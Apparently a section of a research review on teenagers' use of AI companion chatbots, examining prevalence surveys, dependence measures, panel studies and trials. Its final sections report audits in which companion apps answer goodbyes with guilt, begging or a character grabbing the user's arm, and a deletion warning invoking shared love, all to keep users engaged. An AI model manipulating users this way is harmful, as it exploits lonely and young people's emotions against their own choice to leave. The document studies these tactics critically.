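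### The claim that more than half of teenagers use companions

Drexel University opened its announcement of the study with an estimate that more than half of US teenagers regularly use companion chatbots, but it named no source. The figure could not have come from the study's 318 posts, which don't show how common use is among teenagers. The most likely source is a survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb and Mann (2025) reported that 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and that 52 percent were regular users.

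Some coverage has since merged the two pieces of research. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Causing Addiction-Like Harm Among U.S. Teens* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, presents "widespread use" of Character.AI, Replika and Kindroid as one of the Drexel study's findings. The Drexel team did not measure how many teenagers use these apps.

Robb and Mann define a regular user as someone who interacts with a companion at least a few times a month. Daily use was much rarer, with 8 percent of all teenagers using a companion several times a day and another 5 percent once a day.

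Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that 72 percent of teenagers had tried a companion and that "more than half of those" used companions at least a few times a month. The 52 percent figure for regular use is a share of all teenagers, so about 72 percent (52/72) of those who had tried a companion were regular users. Reading the Axios wording as 52 percent of the 72 percent would wrongly imply that only 37 percent of all teenagers were regular users.

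NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 for the survey between April 30 and May 14, 2025. It drew 719 of them from a panel that it recruits by selecting US households at random. The other 341 came from Prodege, a company that finds panel members through emails, phone alerts and banners. NORC weighted the answers to match the country's teenagers by age, sex, region, race and parents' education, and adjusted further for the Prodege group. Weighting cannot fully correct for unmeasured differences, and teenagers who join an online panel may also be more eager to try a chatbot. Nonresponse is a concern even in the randomly selected group, which had a cumulative response rate of 10.3 percent, counting losses at every stage from recruitment to the final questionnaire.

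The margin of error is 4.2 percentage points, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 48 to 56 percent. "About half" would have been a safer description than "more than half". The interviews took place six months before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, so the present tense in Drexel's 2026 announcement was already doubtful for the product the study examined.

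### How the definition affects the figure

Robb and Mann showed the teenagers a definition of AI companions before asking about their use. They described companions as like "digital friends or characters" that one can text or talk with at any time, and named Character.AI and Replika as examples. Using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count, but using homework helpers, image generators or voice assistants that just answer questions did not count.

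Including ChatGPT is reasonable because some teenagers do use it for company, but the definition also listed activities that suit any chatbot, such as chatting about one's interests or getting a different perspective on something tough. A boy who uses ChatGPT for chemistry and one evening asks it how to apologize to his brother could fairly answer that he has used a companion. If he asks for such advice a few times a month, he counts as a regular user.

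Robb and Mann acknowledge that some respondents may have inflated the figures by counting general AI use, such as homework help. According to Education Week (2025), Robb found the percentage so high that he wondered whether teenagers had confused companions with the language models behind them.

On another survey question, about how they used or viewed AI companions, 33 percent of the teenagers chose at least one social use. They could choose more than one answer.

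| Use | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|
| Conversation or social practice | 18% |
| Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Role-playing or imaginative scenarios | 12% |
| As a friend or best friend | 9% |
| Romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% |

If 72 percent of teenagers had tried a companion and only 33 percent reported a social use, at least 39 percent had tried one without reporting a social use, which is more than half of those who had tried one. If a companion chatbot is defined as a product that people use for an ongoing social relationship, 33 percent is a better estimate of how many teenagers use one than 52 percent. Even 33 percent is probably too high, because someone who practices a conversation once has not formed a relationship. The 9 percent who saw a companion as a friend fit the definition more closely, but that figure leaves out teenagers who spend hours on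 roleplay without considering any character a friend.

Robb and Mann also report that 31 percent of teenagers found conversations with companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends. They asked all 1,060 respondents this question, including the 28 percent who had never used a companion, and only 2 percent gave no answer. Many teenagers must therefore have made the comparison without ever having used a companion.

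### Surveys from 2026

Common Sense Media's most recent survey covers 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), Supreet Mann reports that 77 percent of teenagers had used AI in their free time and that 47 percent did so at least weekly. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but 36 percent of nine-year-olds had used one. The survey counts chatbots and companions together, so it does not update the 52 percent figure from 2025.

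NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) combined this survey with one by the Jed Foundation, which works to prevent suicide among young people. In the Jed survey, 90 percent of students had used a chatbot. Nearly two-thirds used AI both for schoolwork and as a companion, or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That category is very broad and could include teenagers like the fifteen-year-old who told NPR he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. Nothing in his account suggests a relationship with the chatbot.

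The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes more than 5,500 middle and high school students from 21 schools and districts enrolled in the foundation's own programs. The sample is not national, and schools that sign up for help with mental health may differ from those that do not.

Two other American surveys show how much the figures depend on the question asked. According to MediaPost's *AI Chatbots Join Social Media In Teens' Digital Lives*, the Pew Research Center asked about AI chatbots in general and found that nearly two-thirds of those aged 13 to 17 use one, more than a quarter of them daily. RAND, a research institute, asked more narrowly whether young people had used a chatbot for mental health advice, in a nationally representative survey of people aged 12 to 21. The Washington Times (2026) reports that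 nearly one in five had, and that this was more common among those aged 18 to 21 than among those aged 12 to 17.

The largest survey, published in November 2026 by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports in one place that 33 percent "had an AI companion" and in another that 33 percent used AI as a companion. The first description suggests a continuing relationship, but the second could include someone who used AI this way for a single evening. The figure also cannot represent teenagers under 18, in the United States or elsewhere, because most of the ages covered are adult.

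In most countries, people who used AI as a companion most often rated the relationship as medium quality. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated it as high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 Americans aged 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| | | Uses one at least a few times a month | 52% |
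| | | Reports a social use | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, October 2026 | Teenagers in a US sample of 1,211 aged 9–17 | Ever used a chatbot or companion in free time | 77% |
| Pew | Americans aged 13–17 | Uses an AI chatbot | Nearly two-thirds |
| Jed Foundation | Over 5,500 students in its programs | Ever used an AI chatbot | 90% |
| RAND | Americans aged 12–21 | Used a chatbot for mental health advice | Nearly 20% |
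| Gallup | About 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

These figures are hard to reconcile at face value. Teenagers who use ChatGPT or Character.AI as a companion should be a subset of those who use chatbots, yet the 72 percent for companions is higher than Pew's share for chatbots of every kind. Part of the difference may be that the companion figure counts teenagers who had ever tried one, while Pew's counts those who currently use a chatbot.

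Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) removes that difference. The firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 people aged 9 to 17 for it in March 2026. Of those aged 13 to 15, 71 percent had ever used an AI chatbot, as had 77 percent of those aged 16 and 17. If there were similar numbers of respondents at each age, that makes about 73 percent of those aged 13 to 17. If both surveys were right, nearly every teenager who had ever used a chatbot by March 2026 had already used one as a companion ten months earlier. Many respondents in 2025 probably counted ordinary chatbot use as companion use. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2026 question gave ChatGPT and similar assistants as examples, and some Character.AI users may not have counted it as a chatbot of that kind.

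In the March survey, 39 percent of AI users aged 13 to 15 and 48 percent of those aged 16 and 17 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. This works out to about 38 percent of all teenagers, close to the 33 percent who reported a social use in 2025. But only 13 percent of AI users of all ages in the survey had these discussions at least once a week, and only 5 percent of everyone surveyed would turn to a chatbot before an adult or a friend.

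### Signs of dependence

In the same survey, Common Sense Media asked young people who used AI about dependence. It counted three answers as signs:

- It would be "very hard" or "somewhat hard" to stop using AI for a month.
- They agreed that they had difficulty starting or completing homework without AI.
- They agreed that AI sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do.

The share of AI users who count as dependent varies greatly with the number of signs required.

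| Signs required | Share of AI users aged 9–17 |
|---|---|
| At least one | 29% |
| At least two | 12% |
| All three | 4% |

The cutoff within a single question matters just as much. Twenty percent of AI users thought a month without AI would be very or somewhat hard, but only 4 percent chose "very hard". A reporter could cite either figure as the share of young users who show signs of dependence.

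None of these percentages measures how many teenagers depend on companion chatbots. The survey covered AI of every kind, including summaries in search results. The count combines reliance on AI for homework with emotional reliance, as some of the newer chatbot scales may also do. The three questions leave out failed attempts to quit, lost sleep and neglected friends, which are among the main complaints in the Drexel posts. Common Sense Media presents the count as descriptive, and researchers have not validated it as a scale by testing it against other evidence of the problem.

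The answers are more useful for showing which young people might be at risk. Among AI users who found it very or pretty hard to make friends, 22 percent felt that AI sometimes understood them better than most people do, compared with 8 percent of those who had no difficulty. The figure was 25 percent among users who had discussed their feelings with AI and 3 percent among those who had not. These comparisons do not show whether the trouble with friends or the reliance on AI came first.

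Very loose criteria can make dependence look almost universal. Common Sense Media cites its earlier research on phones, in which over two-thirds of those aged 11 to 17 found it difficult to stop using technology once they had started, or used it to escape negative feelings. Criteria that most of an age group meets cannot identify those who need help. By another measure, young people's attachment to AI is fairly weak. When Common Sense Media's October survey asked them to name the one platform they couldn't live without, 4 percent chose ChatGPT, while 32 percent of teenagers chose YouTube.

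### Why the share above a cutoff can mislead

A full dependence scale usually has more items than this, often one or more for each component of addiction. Researchers add up the answers or count the components present, then treat everyone above a cutoff as having a problem. The same teenager, with four of Griffiths's six components, would count under a rule that requires most of them but not under Griffiths's own, stricter rule.

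Even a well-chosen cutoff produces errors, and these matter most when the problem is rare. Two properties of a scale determine how many there are. Its sensitivity is the share of dependent people who score above the cutoff, and its specificity is the share of other people who score below it. If p is the true share of dependent people, then

share above the cutoff = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

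Consider again the two imaginary populations of teenage users, A and B, that would both have produced 318 posts. Suppose a scale has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, which would be good for a short questionnaire.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly dependent | 1% | 20% |
| Dependent and above the cutoff | 0.9% | 18% |
| Not dependent but above the cutoff | 9.9% | 8% |
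| Total above the cutoff | 10.8% | 26% |
| Truly dependent among those above it | 8% | 69% |

The survey would report a rate almost eleven times too high in population A but only moderately too high in population B. In population A, eleven of every twelve teenagers above the cutoff would not have a problem. To find out which population theirs resembles, researchers need to interview some teenagers on both sides of the cutoff and see how many really have a problem.

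### A denominator for the posts

Even with its errors, this imaginary survey would distinguish the two populations, which no collection of posts can do. Among 1,000 randomly chosen teenage users, about 108 would score above the cutoff in population A and about 260 in population B. The survey works because it also counts the teenagers who are fine, which gives it the denominator that the Drexel study lacks.

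In the 2025 survey, 80 percent of the 758 teenagers who had used a companion spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6 percent spent more time with companions. Entertainment and curiosity were the most common reasons for use, at 30 and 28 percent, and fewer than one in ten said that companions helped them feel less lonely. In the Drexel posts that gave a reason, the reason was mostly emotional support. Both results can be correct, since the Drexel team searched for people who were struggling.

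But 6 percent of 758 is about 45 teenagers, and the 1 percent who spent "much more" time with companions is about eight. A general survey therefore reaches very few of the people the posts describe, and its answers give little detail about each one. For example, a teenager who ticks "very hard" may be thinking of homework or of a character she talks to every night.

The figures on use are also self-reported, and Robb and Mann warn that teenagers may underreport behavior they consider problematic. Phone or company records would show how long teenagers spend on each app. Robb and Mann recommend that future studies examine which platforms teenagers use, how long and intense their sessions are, and what the conversations contain. To estimate how many teenagers share the problem described in the posts, researchers would also have to survey teenagers about whether they had tried to stop and failed.

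## Studies over time and experiments on cause and effect

The Drexel posts do not show whether heavy chatbot use harms teenagers or whether teenagers who are already struggling use chatbots more. Both can be true if a bad month leads to more chatting and the chatting makes the next month worse. Sometimes another event, such as a divorce or a move to a new town, causes both the low mood and the chatting. One-time surveys cannot separate these possibilities either.

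Researchers can learn more about cause and effect by questioning the same people more than once, in a panel study. Suppose two girls depend equally on a chatbot in spring, and one of them is more depressed. If girls like her are regularly more dependent than the others by autumn, the depression came before the increase in dependence. But the depressed girl may also differ from the other in ways nobody measured. Her parents' divorce, for example, could still explain both problems.

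To deal with unmeasured differences between users, researchers can randomly assign people to chatbots. The groups then differ only by chance at the start, so a clear difference at the end must come from the assignment. Kirk and colleagues describe two such British trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a language model internally to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and randomly assigned each person one of five levels. People in one trial talked to it daily for four weeks, while those in the other had a single exposure and answered the same questions about loneliness, depression and social contact a month later. If people assigned a warmer chatbot grow more attached, it can't be because lonely people chose the warmer one. But researchers can assign only what is practical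 and ethical, which in this field usually means a few minutes of use a day for a few weeks.

### Panel studies of students

The main panel study of adolescents is also an old one. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese students, whose average age was 13, in the spring and autumn terms of 2022. They measured depression and anxiety with standard questionnaires, and AI dependence with five statements adapted from smartphone addiction scales, such as having tried and failed to spend less time on AI. They then estimated two equations together:

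dependence in autumn = a × dependence in spring + b × depression in spring

depression in autumn = c × depression in spring + d × dependence in spring

The equations also adjusted for age, gender and the family's economic standing. b should be above zero if distress leads to dependence, and d should be above zero if dependence leads to distress. The researchers repeated the analysis with anxiety in place of depression.

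| In spring | In autumn | Effect (β) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 | below 0.001 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 | below 0.001 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 | 0.188 |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 | 0.191 |

The β of 0.104 means that if two students were equally dependent in spring, one who was a standard deviation more depressed would on average be about a tenth of a standard deviation more dependent by autumn. Huang and colleagues class this as a medium effect for such models, though it would be hard to notice in any one student. They found no clear effect of dependence on later depression. Based on the p-value, that effect probably lies between about −0.01 and 0.045, a range that allows for a small average effect but not a medium one.

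Students who used AI to escape their problems or to avoid being alone were also more dependent by autumn (β = 0.115 and 0.107 in the depression analysis), while using it for fun or information did not predict dependence. This pattern fits the compensation explanation.

But the students were mostly not describing companion chatbots. The researchers defined AI to include voice assistants such as Siri, robots and chatbots. The published definition also names ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, neither of which was public in spring 2022, so the students can't have seen exactly that wording in the first survey. A thirteen-year-old who felt lost without a smart speaker was in a very different position from one who stays up all night talking to a character that claims to love them. The study is good early evidence that unhappy adolescents become more dependent on AI, but it does little to show that dependence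 on today's companion chatbots is harmless.

Newer longitudinal studies have done little to fill the gap. In September 2026, Nagata, Hur and colleagues, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, called the longitudinal evidence on adolescents "especially limited", and for depression and anxiety they described only the Chinese study. Other researchers have followed somewhat older students, with mixed results. For *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a team surveyed Chinese students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which predicted more loneliness. Both findings could hold for the same person, since a shy student might find the chatbot comforting and also become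 more nervous around people.

The team also tried a stricter model that separates lasting differences between students from changes within each student. Without that separation, students who are always lonely and always online can make it look as if one leads to the other. The model did not converge, meaning the software could not find a stable answer. Huang and colleagues could not have made this separation either, because they had only two surveys.

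In another three-wave study, *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, students who depended more on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, and those who avoided them less tended to have less anxiety later. The researchers warn against concluding that dependence protects anyone. Their dependence scale covers worries about being replaced by AI and pressure to keep up with others, so a student could score high without ever using a companion chatbot.

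### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

In the best panel study on loneliness, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people with an average age of 40 answered at least one survey, and 979 answered all four. At any given time, 26 to 30 percent had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking a chatbot for advice on life decisions.

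People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. Each seemed to increase the other, but the researchers had measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection.

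There is therefore stronger evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use than that chatbot use leads to loneliness. The first link appeared on both measures and agrees with the Chinese finding on depression and anxiety. Whether the second appeared depended on which question the researchers asked, and they call their analyses exploratory. Even so, because most participants used chatbots lightly or not at all, and the surveys were four months apart, the study might have missed a bad period among the few heavy users.

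### Well-being among adult Character.AI users

Researchers at Stanford and their colleagues also studied Character.AI, the platform in the Drexel study. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and 237 of them also donated chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

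Only 11.8 percent of the participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 percent used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship. Those who chose companionship reported lower well-being than people who used the app just as intensively for other reasons (β = −0.48, 95 percent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). Well-being was measured as the average of six answers on topics such as life satisfaction, mood, loneliness and support from other people.

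The researchers also report that this gap was wider among people who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more. It is easy to take that to mean that heavier companionship use goes with lower well-being, but their coefficients show this only for confiding. Adding the coefficients together gives the change in well-being that went with one standard deviation more of each behavior:

| | Mainly companionship | Mainly other reasons |
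|---|---|---|
| More intensive use | −0.01 | +0.30 |
| More self-disclosure | −0.30 | +0.08 |

Among people who came for companionship, intensive users reported no lower well-being than light users. The gap between companionship users and others widened with intensity because intensive users with other motives reported higher well-being. However, the companionship users who confided most did report lower well-being. Both results rest on the roughly 133 people who named companionship as their main reason. When the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions instead, neither interaction was statistically significant.

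None of this shows cause and effect, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They surveyed each person only once, and unhappy people may seek companionship more and have more to confide. The donated chats make that plausible, since 60.8 percent of those with high self-disclosure involved emotional distress and 18 percent involved suicidal thoughts. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts was very likely already unhappy.

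Stanford HAI's own article, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, is less careful. Its headline suggests causation, and it reports that intense use among people with small social networks went with poor well-being. People with few friends did report lower well-being overall, but the paper's coefficients imply that among them, intensive users felt better than light users, and by a wider margin than among people with many friends. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign that heavy use weakens the benefits of friendship, but the numbers fit equally well with the idea that chatbots help most where friends are missing. A large Japanese study, cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, likewise found that companion use went with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely adults, but it doesn't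 establish cause either.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a second survey, conducted about a year after the first. Of the 1,182 adults who took the first survey, 439 took the second. The first survey used the same recruitment rules as the earlier study and overlapped with it in time, so the two studies probably share many participants.

Intensity of chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, after the researchers controlled for initial well-being and later chatbot use (β = −0.03, p = 0.51). Neither did companionship use or self-disclosure. But people who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to still do so a year later, and heavy use at that point was associated with lower well-being. These indirect effects were very small, at an estimated −0.02 to −0.03. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person,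 which accounted for most of the link between chatbot use and well-being.

The title says sustained companionship predicts lower well-being, but the researchers measured current chatbot use, time with people and well-being on the same day, in the second survey. They had not asked about time with people in the first. Chatbots may have replaced friends, or people who had lost friends may have kept using chatbots. Unlike Huang and colleagues, the researchers did not test whether low well-being at the start led to heavier use later. Intensive users, the people they most needed to hear from, were also less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but it can't fully make up for losing 63 percent of the sample.

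### A before-and-after study of Replika users

Researchers can sometimes imitate a trial with existing records by matching each user of a product to a similar person who did not use it. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) did this with nearly 2,000 Replika users on Reddit, comparing their posts from the year before they first mentioned using a companion with those from the year after. The users' later posts dealt more with their relationships and contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

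Aalto describes the work as one of the first long-term causal examinations of AI companions. It is stronger than a single survey because each user's earlier posts provide a baseline. Its weakness is that whatever leads someone to start using a companion may also change what they post. A man may install Replika in the week his girlfriend leaves him, then write about relationships and loneliness for months because of the breakup. Matching him to someone with similar earlier posts won't solve this if he didn't see the breakup coming.

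### What happened when researchers assigned chatbots

Trials avoid that problem, but only for the parts of people's behavior that researchers control. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effects of these assignments on loneliness, socializing with people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

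The participants could still decide how long to chat. Those who spent more time each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use. This result most resembles the Reddit posts, but it is only a correlation. The trial did not assign chat time at random, so lonely people may have chatted longer because they were lonely. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial also could not show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

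Guingrich and Graziano included such a comparison in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). They had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games. The companion had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion four weeks after the trial. This is a good reason not to assume that every companion will be habit-forming for every user. But the researchers chose the companion for the participants, who hadn't already spent months talking to it, and most people can stop using an app after ten minutes.

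### Evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness

Chatbots can make people feel better for a while. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a research summary on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) reports experiments in which a short session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. These experiments are the best evidence of benefit because the researchers assigned the sessions. They suggest that the comfort teenagers describe on Reddit is real.

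The comfort may not reduce loneliness over time. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with nearly 300 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with a companion that the researchers had designed to be as supportive as possible, and others wrote one sentence a day in a private journal. Texting with a student reduced loneliness, according to Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026). The students who chatted with the companion did no better than those who wrote in a journal.

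The companion did no worse than the journal either, so this is not evidence of harm. A fellow student also has an advantage that no chatbot can match, because the two students can meet in person. Still, quick relief without lasting improvement fits the negative reinforcement explanation of addiction, because a user whose loneliness returns by the next evening has a reason to open the app again.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

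Researchers can also test for harm by taking the chatbot away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). Those who took it also met more people in person and spent more time socializing. Two weeks after returning to AI, they were still less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.16, p = 0.02).

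Because chance decided who took the longer break, this experiment is better evidence of cause than any of the panel studies. The result is surprising because 84.4 percent of the participants used AI mostly to get things done. Some explained that without it they had asked other people for help. If this explains the result, AI made people a little lonelier because they asked others for help less often, not because they were attached to a character. The participants also knew which group they were in, and people who expect a break from technology to do them good may report that it did. Neither p-value is far below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result needs repeating.

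### How far the results apply to teenagers who roleplay

None of these trials was designed to study 13- to 17-year-olds on a roleplay platform. The first-semester students are closest in age, since many were probably only a year or two older than the oldest teenagers in the Drexel posts. But they had just arrived in a new place where nearly everyone was looking for friends, and a random classmate may help a fifteen-year-old less if the teenager has known the same classmates for years.

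The amount of use is a bigger obstacle. Ten minutes a day for 21 days is three and a half hours in total, while one teenager in the Drexel posts recalled spending more than ten hours on the app in a single day. Finding no harm from the smaller amount is very weak evidence that the larger amount is safe. Researchers can't ethically assign a child to ten hours a day, so trials of this kind can't test the effects of such heavy use directly.

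Averages can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose that a companion makes one user in twenty lonelier by a full standard deviation and leaves the rest unaffected. The average then rises by only 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of size d at the usual threshold, a trial needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

people in each group. For d = 0.05 that is nearly 6,300 people in each group. A trial with 183 people, like that of Guingrich and Graziano, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more, so it would almost certainly miss this one. The users it missed would be the ones most likely to write on Reddit about needing to quit.

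Some of the harm that worries researchers would also take longer to appear than any trial has lasted. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) reports Ha and colleagues' argument that adolescents who take difficult conversations to a chatbot get less practice at having them with friends, parents and partners. A 40-year-old who chats with a companion for a month already has those skills, but a fourteen-year-old may still be learning them, and the effect might show only in later relationships. This is a reason to expect different results in teenagers, but so far it rests mainly on reasoning rather than data. A chatbot could also provide useful practice, as it did for the user who rehearsed with one before speaking to a crush.

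The finding that distress leads to heavier use is the most likely to apply to the Drexel teenagers, because Huang and colleagues observed it in adolescents and Folk and Dunn found something similar in adults. The finding of short-term relief probably applies too. It is still unknown whether heavy roleplay then makes a teenager's life worse, but the trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests a way to find out. In 36 of the Drexel posts, teenagers asked how to quit. With parental consent, researchers could recruit similar teenagers, randomly assign them to get help stopping either now or a month later, and compare the two groups' sleep, schoolwork and mood during that month. This design would not require anyone to use a chatbot more than they already do.

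## Design features that hold users, and the CARE proposals

A companion chatbot's design may also make it harder for teenagers to quit. In 2025, Character.AI users who started to delete their accounts saw a message saying they would lose their characters, their chats, "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together". Shen and colleagues recorded the message and the reaction of a user who found it manipulative and thought that children would get upset and change their minds. Part of the warning is useful, since deletion permanently erases the chats. The word "we" is harder to defend, because the message came from the company and a user who had talked to dozens of characters might not know which one it meant. Shen and colleagues did not measure how many people the message kept from leaving.

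### What happens when users say goodbye

Most people never see a deletion message, but many say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12 to 23 percent of conversations across three datasets. The share could exceed half in the longest conversations, so heavy users see a chatbot's reply to a goodbye most often.

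The team then sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps. They used GPT-4o to simulate a user who exchanged four rounds of messages with a character and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers marked the replies that used emotional pressure to prolong the chat.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
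| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

In the abstract, De Freitas and colleagues report manipulation in 37 percent of 1,200 "real farewells". That figure is the average for the first five apps, and it falls to 31 percent when Flourish, a wellness app, is included. The apps' replies were real, but the users' messages came from a language model and a list of stock phrases.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the character would suffer, or described it physically holding the user back. The researchers treat this as default behavior because it appeared after only four exchanges, but that doesn't show that anyone at the companies wrote it. On Character.AI, the team tested popular characters, many of which users create. A vampire character may grab a user's arm because its creator described it as possessive, though the company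 still decides whether to allow that behavior.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults, with an average age of 42, chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was worded more plainly in this second experiment.

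| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say first | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

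All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, fits the number of messages. Time rose about sixfold at most, which comes to 82 seconds. The experiment shows that a manipulative reply can delay a user's exit, but it doesn't show whether one can create a habit, because the researchers did not check whether anyone came back the next day.

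People stayed for the "one more thing" mainly out of curiosity. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time people spent after any of the replies. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to go, many of them politely.

Guilt did not explain the extra time either, but the participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to require a closer relationship. A teenager who has talked to the same character for months might respond differently. In the Drexel group's September preprint, Namvarpour and colleagues quote a user whose character acts as if it's upset and doesn't want them to go whenever they mention being away for a while.

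### An audit of five companion apps

Pressure to return also comes from outside the conversation. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi as they were in November 2025. One researcher followed a script through each app, and others marked the app's "dark patterns", designs that, intentionally or not, benefit the company at the user's expense.

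Three of the apps gave users in-app currency for opening them each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave it for turning on notifications. HiWaifu showed a pop-up suggesting similar characters whenever a user closed a chat. Replika kept a "diary" of what the character had supposedly done and thought while the user was away. When the researcher said they planned to delete the app, Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Rauh and colleagues point out that this was a single message, and that a walk-through shows how an app works but not how people respond to it.

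The audits show that these techniques were common in the industry, but neither was designed to test what a fifteen-year-old's account would receive. Replika and Nomi officially admit only adults, and De Freitas and colleagues did not compare age groups on Character.AI. The teenagers in the Drexel posts may therefore have encountered more or fewer of these techniques.

### How four other features could prolong use

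Memory can make a character hard to replace. A girl who had told one character about her sick dog or her quarrel with her sister would have to explain it again to a new one. One user in the September preprint copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters.

Users can personalize the story as well as the character. If a plot gets dull, they can change it or start another, so they may never stop out of boredom. Agreeable replies remove another reason to stop. A friend eventually disagrees, gets tired or wants to talk about her own day, but the chatbot can go on complimenting users for as long as they keep typing. Notifications bring back users who have already left.

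These explanations are plausible, but researchers have tested them much less than the replies to a goodbye.

| Feature | Evidence that it prolongs use |
|---|---|
| Memory | Studies link it to familiarity and self-disclosure, not to time spent |
| Personalization | Users' own accounts, including 22 roleplay entries in the British Columbia study |
| Agreeable replies | Users' own accounts, including 13 companion entries in the same study |
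| Notifications | Auditors found them but did not measure their effect |
| Manipulative farewells | Randomized experiments with adults, over a few minutes |

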